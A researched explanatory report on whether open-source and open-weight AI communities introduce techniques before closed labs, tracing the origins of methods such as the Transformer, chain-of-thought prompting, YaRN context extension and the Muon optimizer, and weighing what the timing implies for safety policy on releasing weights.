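# Whether Open-Source Communities Introduce AI Techniques First, and What Open Weights Mean for Safety

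## What open weights are, and what the claim about open communities says

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and whoever has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model, which outsiders can use only through a service that Anthropic or a partner runs. Since 2023, some engineers and open-source advocates have argued that people who develop AI in public come up with new methods before the closed companies do. Some also conclude that restricting the release of weights does little for safety, because the new methods will appear in the open anyway.

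### Weights, training and fine-tuning

Today's models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that when a model gets something wrong during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better. In the simplest version, the algorithm replaces each weight w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where L measures the error, ∂L/∂w is how fast the error grows as w grows, and η is a small step size.

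Developers train models in stages, starting with pre-training, which exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and produces a general "base model". This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which can cost very little, trains the finished model further on new data, for instance to make it follow instructions or read medical notes. One variety, distillation, trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Few organisations can pay for pre-training, but a great many people can afford to fine-tune, and much of the argument about open communities depends on this difference.

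### From a paid service to full publication

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues give a finer scale with examples. Google gave outside users no access to its Flamingo model. Midjourney's image generator works only inside the company's own application. Programmers can call Claude 4 from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and OpenAI's customers can also fine-tune GPT-5 that way, though OpenAI keeps the weights. The weights of Llama 4 and R1 can be downloaded. The BigScience research project released BLOOM's weights, data and code under a licence that restricts some uses. The most open models come with all three and no such restriction.

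Most downloadable models that people call "open source" do not meet the definition of open-source AI set by the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The AI definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Developers may withhold data that they cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, if they describe it in detail. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reports that when volunteers tested models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components or had incompatible licences.

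Models that are open in the stricter sense make up a shrinking share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Models with published training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and about 39% in 2025. In 2025, downloads of models that were only open-weight also overtook those of open-source models for the first time.

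For misuse, it matters mainly whether a model's weights are open. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that access to weights is the key to repurposing a model. Open code and data matter more for invention. In Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough*, the computer scientist James Landay says that open weights let people run a model, while open source lets them build the next thing.

### Who counts as open

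These arguments involve four groups of developers. Volunteer communities are hobbyists and independent researchers who work in public on forums and code-sharing sites. Academics work at universities and research institutes and usually publish what they find. Open-weight companies, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, train large models and publish the weights, often without the training data. Closed labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models private.

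The line between closed labs and open communities is not sharp. Google, a closed lab, released T5 in full, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), an industry letter, urges policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Its signatories include OpenAI, Google and EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers on a chat server.

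The groups also depend on one another. High training costs keep many organisations from contributing new base models, as *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) notes, while a much more varied group contributes datasets, methods and fine-tuned versions. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) says that the open-source community working on language models relies heavily on large corporations being willing to release theirs. Download figures can hide this dependence. Longpre and colleagues found that companies accounted for 69% of downloads up to 2022 but 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated users rose from 17% to 39%. But over 22% of recent downloads came from intermediaries such as lmstudio-community and mlx-community, which specialise in converting other developers' models into more convenient formats. A rising share of downloads is therefore evidence about who distributes models, not about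 who invented what is in them.

Whether open source introduced a technique first can depend on who counts as open source. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits DeepSeek with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several of a model's answers to the same question against each other, and with MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) describes how other researchers adopted GRPO after DeepSeek released it. GRPO can count as an open-source invention if the term includes open-weight companies, but under a definition limited to volunteers, it is a technique that open source adopted.

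The widest definition of the open side includes all published research. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argued in July 2026 that every current AI system exists because researchers shared their work. Its example was the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. The history is right, but the transformer came from researchers at Google. If a paper by a closed lab's own staff counts for the open side, then the open side comes first almost by definition for as long as the labs keep publishing.

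### The leaked Google memo

Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, wrote the best-known version of the claim. *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023) reports that he posted a critique on an internal system in early April 2023 and that colleagues shared it thousands of times. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May in Patel and Ahmad's *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023), noting that it did not agree with it. A "moat" here is a lasting advantage over competitors. Sernau thought Google and OpenAI had been watching each other while open-source developers were "lapping" them both.

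Sernau's evidence came from about six weeks of activity. Meta had announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and given the weights only to researchers who applied. By 3 March the weights had leaked. Sernau listed what people did with them, nearly day by day. The table gives most of his entries. The last column was added because he called all of it open source.

| Date (2023) | What happened | Who did it | Group |
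|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | LLaMA ran, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi hobby computer | Artem Andreenko | Volunteer |
| 13 March | Alpaca: LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions | Stanford | Academic |
| 13 March | The same kind of fine-tuning in hours on one consumer graphics card | Eric Wang | Volunteer |
| 18 March | LLaMA ran at a practical speed on a MacBook's ordinary processor | Georgi Gerganov | Volunteer |
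| 19 March | Vicuna, a chat model, for $300 of training | Several universities | Academic |
| 25 March | GPT4All, a model and a collection of others, for $100 | Nomic | Company |
| 28 March | Models on the GPT-3 design, trained from scratch | Cerebras, a chip maker | Company |
| 3 April | Koala, a chat model, for $100 | Berkeley | Academic |
| 15 April | Open Assistant: a chat model and a public dataset of human feedback | Online project | Volunteer |

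Much of this work relied on two techniques. Gerganov used quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, a model with 13 billion weights shrinks from about 26 gigabytes to 6.5 and fits on a laptop. Wang used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a large matrix of weights W, while LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while two matrices of width 8 hold 65,536 in total, 256 times fewer. People could also share the small correction without passing on Meta's weights. Sernau complained that Google was making too little use of LoRA, but he did not credit volunteers with inventing it.

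Sernau wrote that open developers were doing with $100 and 13 billion weights what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. But the $100 covered only fine-tuning, and Meta had already paid for the pre-training. Of the projects in the table, only Cerebras trained its own base models. Vicuna's makers also used dialogues with OpenAI's ChatGPT that users had posted online. This shows how quickly outsiders can build on a capable model once they have its weights, and it somewhat weakens the idea that they could have managed without the companies.

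### Three claims in one

Sernau's text supports at least three different claims, and people who cite it slide between them.

One claim is that open groups invent new techniques first. Sernau wrote that problems Google still regarded as open were already "solved and in people's hands", and that many of the new ideas came from ordinary people. Testing this claim requires a list of techniques with the date and inventor of each.

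Another is that open groups are the first to have models with a given capability. Sernau called the best open variants largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT, but granted that Google's models kept a slight edge in quality. His evidence was weak. Vicuna's makers used GPT-4 as the judge, a method Sernau himself called suspect. In Koala's test, human raters preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time, but ChatGPT was still slightly ahead. Closed models have kept the lead since then. Their lead on Epoch AI's index of general capability has averaged four months since January 2026.

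The last version of the claim is that open groups spread techniques by making them cheap and widely available, even if they may invent nothing. The memo is strongest on this point, since nearly every row of the table records somebody making an existing thing smaller, cheaper or easier to get. Later versions of the argument rely on the same kind of case. In *We Have No Moat*, Zemlin (2025), the head of the Linux Foundation, took up Sernau's slogan and wrote that open source had always innovated faster than closed development. His main example was Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. Hugging Face released an open version a day later, and five other open competitors soon appeared. Zemlin conceded that Hugging Face's version was not yet comparable. The example is impressive evidence of fast copying, but OpenAI had the product first.

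SemiAnalysis has since supported the view that open communities spread techniques rather than introduce them first. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras. It finds that a closed lab started each era, and that others then worked out the advance and caught up, faster each time.

Whether open groups or closed labs introduce techniques first matters for safety because it affects where governments should look for new methods and how much warning they get. If open groups invent first, a government that watches only a handful of closed labs will miss new methods, and rules that bind only those labs will come too late. If open groups follow, the labs' models show early what will soon be available to everyone, which leaves time to prepare. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI concluded that this lag gives policymakers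 and labs time to assess new capabilities, as Time reported. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise treats the size of the gap as a current question for policymakers and cyber defenders in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A short delay is less useful than a long one, though, and any delay helps only if someone uses it. The order also doesn't determine a particular release's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what people could already do.

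### Three dates for one technique

Deciding who introduced a technique first requires a date, and a technique can have three. First private use is the day a group gets it working, whether or not anyone outside knows. First publication is the day someone publishes a description that others could follow. First open reproduction is the day someone publicly releases working code or weights that use it.

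Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, show that a technique can appear in a product before it is published or openly reproduced. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 without publishing the recipe. DeepSeek described its own recipe in January 2025 and released R1's weights with it, so publication and open reproduction came together, about four months after OpenAI's product. Under the stricter meaning of open source, reproduction came later still, because DeepSeek had held back its dataset and training code. In February 2025, Zemlin wrote, Hugging Face was still recreating them. Only OpenAI knows when it first had the technique working, and outsiders cannot be sure that the two recipes are the same.

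The date when a closed lab first used a technique is usually unknown, but it can be long before the public learns of it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so any new methods used in its training were at least that old when the public first saw the model. Volunteers and academics have less reason to withhold results, so they tend to publish a technique soon after first using it. A history based on publication dates is therefore biased towards open groups. If a closed lab uses an idea privately for a year and a university team then finds and publishes it, the university will get the credit. Where an open group seems to lead by three or four months, a delay as long as GPT-4's would be enough to reverse the order.

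## Tracing the techniques in large models to their inventors

One way to test whether open groups invent techniques first is to list the techniques used in well-known models and look up who published each one. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) did this for the ten language models trained with the most compute among those their developers had documented by June 2023. The ten included Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's LLaMA. The researchers left out GPT-4, which was larger, because OpenAI had disclosed too little about it.

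The candidate techniques came from a published survey of language models. Cottier's team traced each technique to the earliest publication that introduced it and could be found by following citations from the survey or one of the models' papers. They then counted how many of the ten models adopted each technique. Techniques from Google, not counting DeepMind, had 55 adoptions, compared with 19 for OpenAI's and 13 for Meta's.

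This ranking cannot show whether companies invent more techniques than universities, because it covers only companies and omits purely academic techniques such as Adam, a widely used rule for adjusting weights. It also depends on how finely the techniques are divided, since three of the 26 come from the one Google paper that introduced the Transformer in 2017. The team excluded techniques whose origins were too unclear, such as weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly during training and has roots in much older statistics. Without one debatable entry, the use of worked examples in a prompt, Meta would have passed OpenAI, but Google's lead is too large for such choices to affect its rank.

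### Who published the techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) has a longer list that also covers universities. It draws 36 pre-training techniques from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models from 2024, and from the earlier models they built on. The list includes techniques that the developers used or cited as the inspiration for something they used. The appendix labels 29 as industry and 7 as academic.

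FlashAttention and AdamW are among the techniques that came from academia. FlashAttention speeds up attention, the operation that determines how much each word in a text draws on the others. It computes attention in blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory, so the chip spends less time moving data, and the result is mathematically the same. AdamW improves on the simple update rule w − η·∂L/∂w by adjusting each weight's step according to the recent size of its ∂L/∂w. It also separately shrinks each weight from w to (1 − ηλ)w, where λ is a small constant, to keep weights from growing unnecessarily large.

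The Transformer and multi-head latent attention (MLA) both came from industry. Earlier networks read text one word at a time, while Google's Transformer uses attention to process all the words at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. But a Transformer needs a lot of memory to write a long answer, because it has to keep several lists of numbers for every earlier word. With MLA, DeepSeek's model keeps one short compressed list per word and works from that instead.

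"Industry" includes firms that behave very differently. Barnett's appendix doesn't name the companies, but the papers it cites do, so the count can be broken down further. The table sorts the companies by how they treated their strongest language models in 2024. "Other firms" were not mainly known for such a model.

| Who published the technique | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 7 | FlashAttention, AdamW, byte-pair encoding (splits text into word fragments) |
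| Open-weight companies: Meta (6), DeepSeek (5) | 11 | MLA, line-level removal of duplicate text |
| Closed labs: Google with DeepMind (7), OpenAI (1) | 8 | Transformer, grouped-query attention (a memory saver), Chinchilla scaling laws |
| Other firms: Nvidia (3), Microsoft (3), four smaller companies (1 each) | 10 | Tensor parallelism (splits a model across chips), rotary position embedding (marks word order) |
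| Volunteer communities | 0 | |

So most of the industry techniques did not come from closed labs. The firms, including the closed labs, also published all 29, or Barnett could not have listed them. Every technique in the table therefore counts as open development if that term includes published research, but the table does not support the claim that volunteers introduced them.

The count of 11 techniques for open-weight companies needs correcting because Meta and DeepSeek also made the two models. Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite their own work, and 5 of the 17 techniques listed for DeepSeek-V3 are DeepSeek's own, while 4 of the 24 listed for Llama 3 are Meta's. Excluding those nine leaves 27 techniques, of which only 2 came from open-weight companies, both Meta ideas that DeepSeek adopted. Google and OpenAI still account for 8. Two of DeepSeek's five also built on ideas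 that others had published, OpenAI's on filling in the middle of a text and Meta's on predicting several words at once. The bias would have favoured Google if Google had described its Gemini models in the same detail.

Universities supplied only 7 of the 36 techniques, although they published more than three times as many papers on large general-purpose models as industry did. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 such papers from academic institutions and 1,425 from industry. Part of the reason is that developers of large models need ways to spread training over many chips, which few universities can try. Nine of the 36 techniques serve this purpose, and only one of those nine is academic. Industry's 81% share of the techniques is not far above its share of AI researchers, which had reached 68% by 2019 according to the Becker Friedman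 Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which uses US Census records.

The labels also oversimplify who did the work. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) has a separate category for teams with at least 30% of their authors from academia and at least 30% from industry, but Barnett used only two categories. Barnett classified LLM.int8(), a quantization method, as industry, and it counts for Meta in the table above, although its lead author was a doctoral student at the University of Washington. Reclassifying a few such papers would narrow the gap between universities and companies but not close it.

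A bigger weakness is that a tally gives every technique the same weight. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed techniques one at a time from small models to estimate how much training compute each saves, then extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023. They estimated that the techniques they examined had together made training 3,360 times more efficient since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer. The other was the Chinchilla finding that developers should increase training data in proportion to the number of weights. Most of the smaller improvements they tested each reduced compute by less than a factor of two.

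Both of the big changes came from Google or from DeepMind, its sister company at the time. Weighting techniques by their effect therefore favours what are now closed labs much more than the table does. The exact figures are uncertain, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model. The measure also counts only saved calculations, so 13 of Barnett's 36 techniques, including FlashAttention, count for little or nothing because they perform mathematically equivalent operations in a faster or more practical way.

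### What the experiments cost

To find out whether limits on compute would slow the invention of new techniques, Barnett added up the compute used in the inventors' reported experiments for each technique and noted the speed of their hardware. The Transformer experiments needed little compute. They all ran on one machine with eight chips and took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. A single H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, could repeat them in about eleven hours at its rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

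About half of the techniques needed no more hardware than eight H100s. A cap on total operations, set at the amount used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The evidence for the hardware half of this result is weaker than the number 36 suggests, because only 23 of the techniques have a hardware figure. Of those, 13 or 14 fit within eight H100s, depending on rounding. None of DeepSeek's five techniques has a hardware figure. The experiments behind MLA took 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have taken eight H100s more than seven months even at full rated speed.

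Costs have also risen quickly. Among techniques that needed real training runs, compute per technique grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Computing power per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of a typical set of experiments has nearly doubled annually. Of the eight techniques dated 2024, seven used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, over 1,500 times the compute used for the Transformer. If the trends hold until 2028, the median technique will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP.

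At $3 per chip-hour, the price used in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), eight H100s cost about $17,000 a month, which a research grant could cover, while 1,000 cost over $2 million, which would take a corporate budget. University teams and well-funded volunteer groups could therefore have made many of the older discoveries in the table and could still make some new ones, but fewer of them could afford the compute used for a typical 2024 discovery.

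These totals are uncertain in both directions. They leave out failed experiments and early exploration, which can be expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies run many experiments and train models they never release before the run that produces a named model. But researchers on a tight budget could spend less by running smaller tests and stopping the unpromising ones sooner.

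Small budgets also favour some kinds of discovery over others. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes techniques that help at any scale from those that pay off mainly in large models. It puts FlashAttention, rotary position embedding and layer normalization (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range) in the first group, and the Transformer and the mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of a network for each word, in the second. In tests on small GPT-style models, the first group's techniques together were equivalent to using up to 3.5 times as much compute, while the second group's made the models worse. A group with eight chips might therefore think of a technique that would help large models, but drop it because it failed in small ones.

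That risk exists even where experiments are very cheap. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* describes a broad comparison of methods for the training that follows pre-training, which cost about $705 in total. Its main finding was that the ranking of the methods changed with the size of the model, so the best method for small models may not be the best for a large one. The Transformer is a counterexample, since eight chips were enough to show that it worked even though its advantage grows with scale.

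### Work that leaves no citation

Both lists rely on citations in published papers, so they miss techniques that closed labs use but never describe, as well as most of what volunteers do. A method explained on a forum or in a code repository appears in Cottier and colleagues' data only if a paper cites it, and their ranking still excludes it if no company was involved. Barnett's list credits a September 2023 Meta paper with a change to rotary position embedding that helps models handle longer texts, but a Reddit user had posted a closely related change that June.

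Even a fair list of 36 might contain nobody from a volunteer community. Of the roughly 6,500 papers covered in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, only 239 came from outside universities and industry, and those include papers from hospitals as well as independent researchers. At that rate, a list of 36 would have about one such entry. The zero in the table is therefore weak evidence that volunteers invent little, though it counts against the idea that they are the main source of the techniques in large models.

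Barnett's list stops at the end of 2024, so it lacks Muon, a rule for adjusting weights. Keller Jordan published Muon on a personal blog that December, and Moonshot later used it in its large Kimi K2 model. A list drawn from 2025 models would have at least one entry with a good claim to come from outside both companies and universities.

These studies mostly leave out the areas where outsiders might do best. Barnett excluded post-training (everything done to a model after pre-training), prompting, and the software that lets models act as agents. Cottier's team included a few post-training and prompting methods, such as instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. These methods came from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. But the team's list ends in mid-2023, just as many people outside the companies were getting capable weights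 to experiment with.

### Newer inventories and post-training

The most recent inventory covers claims of novelty and how well developers tested them. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, sampled 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. Twelve claimed no new architecture or training method. The other 28 made 73 such claims between them, but only 19 of the claims came with a controlled test, meaning a comparison with and without the new part at the same model size and with the same data. For 34 there was no comparison at all. An untested technique may still work, but earlier researchers who put many proposed changes to the Transformer into one shared codebase found that most did not help. A group can be the first to publish a technique that does nothing, and a list based on adoption will count it anyway if others copy the design. (Language models read and coded the 40 reports,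 and no person has yet checked their coding, although a script confirmed that every quotation was real.)

Türkoğlu also traced who reuses whose code in Hugging Face's library of model designs. Of 288 core components that one model's code takes from another's, 80 come from Llama and 13 from DeepSeek-V3, the next largest source. Llama's lead mostly reflects its role in distributing techniques, because its code became a convenient starting point. Meta says Llama's design combined choices from earlier papers. The attention code of Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added and two changed lines, apart from an optional setting. Those lines implement a stabilising step that Qwen's developers credit to a 2023 Google paper.

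DeepSeek's second place is better evidence of invention, because it suggests that other developers use DeepSeek's designs, not just DeepSeek itself. Developers now adopt techniques from other open-weight companies too. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes a model from the Korean company Upstage that alternates three layers of Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention with one layer of Google's grouped-query attention.

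For post-training, the nearest thing to Barnett's list is a survey of published recipes by two researchers who had both worked on open models at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, date the main turning points:

- **March 2022, OpenAI.** InstructGPT set the standard pattern. The model first learns from human demonstrations. A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the first then trains by reinforcement learning to score well with it.
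- **November 2024, Ai2.** Tülu 3 gave the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to training in which a program checks whether an answer is right, as it can in mathematics or code.
- **January 2025, DeepSeek.** R1 made this kind of training, on a large scale, the centre of the recipe.
- **January 2026, Xiaomi.** MiMo Flash V2 introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers train a specialist model for each subject. A general model then writes its own answers, and at each word it learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist would have assigned.

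By June 2026, DeepSeek and Nvidia had both scaled Xiaomi's method to ten or more specialists, though Microsoft did not use it for MAI-Thinking-1.

This inventory credits every turning point after 2022 to a nonprofit or an open-weight company, which makes it the best evidence among the inventories that open groups now introduce techniques first. But it ranks only groups that publish, so it cannot date the unpublished work behind OpenAI's o1, which came out before R1. When Timbers suggested in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026) that the largest labs may not need one of Ai2's methods, Lambert added, "Or they don't tell us." Tracing a technique by its name can also mislead. Lambert noted that DeepSeek-V3's developers described training much like Tülu 3's at almost the same time but did not use Tülu 3's term for it.

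None of the four turning points came from volunteers. The newest recipes may be harder for small groups because of the coordination they require as well as the compute. Lambert said that the work on Ai2's Olmo 3 model had tested the limits of what the organisation could coordinate, and that this partly explained the model's simple recipe. Training ten specialist models in parallel suits a company that can give each one its own team.

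## Who had particular techniques first

About 18 months before Google's paper on chain-of-thought prompting, people playing a text adventure game found that a model does better when it writes out its reasoning. Google gets the credit in inventories based on citations. Histories of single techniques can include cases like this because they are based on forum posts, code repositories and product launches as well as papers.

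### Step-by-step prompting

When OpenAI introduced its GPT-3 language model in mid-2020, few people could use it directly. Others used it through AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types an action and the model continues the story. GPT-3 got most simple multiplication problems wrong when people just asked for the answer. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, players and early users of OpenAI's API discovered in July 2020 that it did better if they set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

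The written steps probably help because GPT-3 has nowhere else to keep intermediate results from one word to the next. They also split a hard problem into easier ones. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, it gets the whole problem right with probability pⁿ. With five steps, raising p from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 59% to 95%.

EleutherAI, then a volunteer group, and several academic groups later rediscovered the trick. Google's researchers published it as chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. The players had already shown that the method could work. The researchers put worked examples in the prompt, measured the effect on standard tests with models of several sizes, and found that small models gained little from it.

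The July 2020 date comes from a writer who publicised the discovery at the time, so the account isn't neutral. Still, the date would have to be wrong by a year and a half for Google to have been first.

The case's implications for openness are less clear, because the players were using a closed model. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, and *NN Inner Monologue* says the effect appears only in models with more than about 80 billion weights. Nobody could download a language model that large in 2020. The discovery is good evidence that thousands of curious users will find things a developer has missed, but the players needed only access to the model, not its weights.

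### Longer context windows

Volunteers did need weights for their next well-documented invention. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle at once. Meta's first LLaMA models had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) report that more than 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on longer texts extended the usable window only to 2,560 tokens.

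The difficulty lies in how LLaMA keeps track of word order. To decide how much one token should draw on another, the model compares two lists of numbers, one for each token. In the version of LLaMA with 7 billion weights, each list has D = 128 numbers. Rotary position embedding groups them into 64 pairs and treats each pair as the hand of a clock. For the token at position m, hand number j turns through the angle m·θⱼ, where

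θⱼ = b^(−2j/D), with b = 10,000 and j running from 0 to 63.

If one token is at position m and another at position n, the comparison between them depends on the difference between their angles, (m − n)·θⱼ. This difference depends on how far apart the tokens are, regardless of where they appear in the text.

In rotary position embeddings, the fastest rotation advances 57.3° per token and completes a full turn in about six tokens. The slowest needs about 54,400 tokens for a full turn, so it moves less than 14° in a window of 2,048 tokens. At position 8,192 it would reach 54°, which is outside the range used in training. Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and found that it rose from about 7 within the original window to over 1,000 at twice the length.

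In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev posted a simple way to extend a model's context window by dividing every position by s, the factor by which the window grows. To go from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, s is 4. Position 8,192 then gets the angles that position 2,048 used to have, so no angle falls outside the range used in training. The model needs a little fine-tuning to adapt to the finer spacing between positions.

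Meta's paper presented the same idea later that month. Chen and colleagues wrote that they had learned of kaiokendev's post just before their release. They had extended models with up to 65 billion weights and reached windows of 32,768 tokens, using up to 128 A100 chips. They also derived a mathematical bound to explain why squeezing positions together is much more stable than running past the end of the old range. The hobbyist published first, but Meta's team was evidently well into its work by then, and nobody outside Meta knows when that work began.

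Dividing positions slows every pair's rotation equally, so neighbouring words now differ by 14.3° in the fastest pair and are harder to tell apart. The Reddit user bloc97, who had read both kaiokendev's post and Meta's paper, suggested changing the base b instead of the positions.

The new base, b′, has to slow the slowest hand by exactly s. That hand is number j = (D − 2)/2, so its speed is b^(−(D−2)/D), and the condition is

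b′^((D−2)/D) = s·b^((D−2)/D).

Raising both sides to the power D/(D − 2) gives

b′ = b·s^(D/(D−2)).

For s = 4, D = 128 and b = 10,000, this is 10,000 × 4^(128/126), or about 40,900. The fastest hand has j = 0, so its speed is 1 radian per token whatever the base. The hands in between slow down by intermediate amounts:

| Hand | Original turn per token | Positions divided by 4 | Base changed to 40,900 |
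|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest (j = 0) | 57.3° | 14.3° | 57.3° |
| Middle (j = 32) | 0.573° | 0.143° | 0.283° |
| Slowest (j = 63) | 0.0066° | 0.0017° | 0.0017° |

bloc97 reported deriving the formula over lunch. It took three changed lines of code and no training, which was just as well, since bloc97 had no means of fine-tuning a model. Tests on 40 long prompts showed much less damage to LLaMA's predictions than dividing the positions did without fine-tuning.

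The formula slightly overstates how far the context can be extended, because some of the middle-frequency dimensions still rotate to angles the model didn't see in training. For a fourfold extension, bloc97 set s to 8 rather than 4, which gives a base of about 82,700. Once people fine-tuned the models, changing the base worked less well than simply dividing the position numbers, as Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) explain in *YaRN*. bloc97 is Bowen Peng, the paper's first author.

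YaRN adjusts each pair of dimensions in a model's rotary position embeddings according to how many full turns the pair makes in the original context window. With LLaMA's 2,048-token window, the 17 fastest pairs make more than 32 turns and keep their speed. The 23 slowest don't complete one turn, so YaRN slows them by a factor of s, the ratio of the new window's length to the original's. It slows the 24 in between by intermediate amounts. YaRN also sharpens attention by multiplying the attention scores by (0.1·ln s + 1)², which is about 1.3 when s is 4. Extending the 7-billion-weight LLaMA to 32,000 tokens this way took 128 hours of A100 time, compared with 640 for Meta's extension to 16,000.

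Companies started using the ideas within weeks. Alibaba's Qwen-7B used a variant that adjusts s as the text gets longer, which Peng's co-author Jeffrey Quesnelle had first posted on Reddit. Meta's Code Llama raised the base to 1,000,000. Peng and colleagues count Meta's change as adoption of bloc97's method, though Meta gave it a different name and may have arrived at it separately.

OpenAI, a closed lab, has also used YaRN. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists it as the method that extended the two models' context windows to 131,072 tokens. Both models are open-weight, so the card does not show whether OpenAI's closed models use YaRN too. Researchers were still building on the method in June 2026, when *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) used it as a baseline.

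This is probably the strongest example of volunteers as inventors. They published first twice, and one of the richest closed labs later used their work. They also depended on others at each stage. Rotary embedding came from a Chinese software firm, and LLaMA's weights came from Meta. By the time of the YaRN paper, Peng and Quesnelle were affiliated with Nous Research and had co-authors at EleutherAI and the University of Geneva.

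### Muon

Muon, Keller Jordan's rule for adjusting a model's weights, came out of a public contest. Participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The contest is based on nanoGPT, a compact training program that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had released. In May 2024 the record was 45 minutes.

AdamW, the usual rule for updating weights, adjusts each weight separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. Muon starts from a running average of recent gradients, which measure how each weight affects the error. Any matrix can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of directions and S gives the strength of each. In practice a few directions dominate the update. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal, so the update becomes approximately UVᵀ. Jordan suspects that this helps the model learn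 from weak directions that matter but would otherwise have little effect.

Computing U, S and V exactly would be far too slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down and puts it five times through a polynomial that changes each strength x into

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵.

Strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 all end up close to 0.7. They are only roughly equal, but tests showed that more precision was unnecessary. The extra arithmetic adds less than 1% to the compute used in typical training.

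Jordan posted the Muon rule on X on 4 October 2024. Eleven days later it set a new record in the contest, improving training speed by 35%. Seven people set the next 12 records, all with Muon. In a larger test, Muon trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL in 80 chip-hours, while AdamW took about 106.

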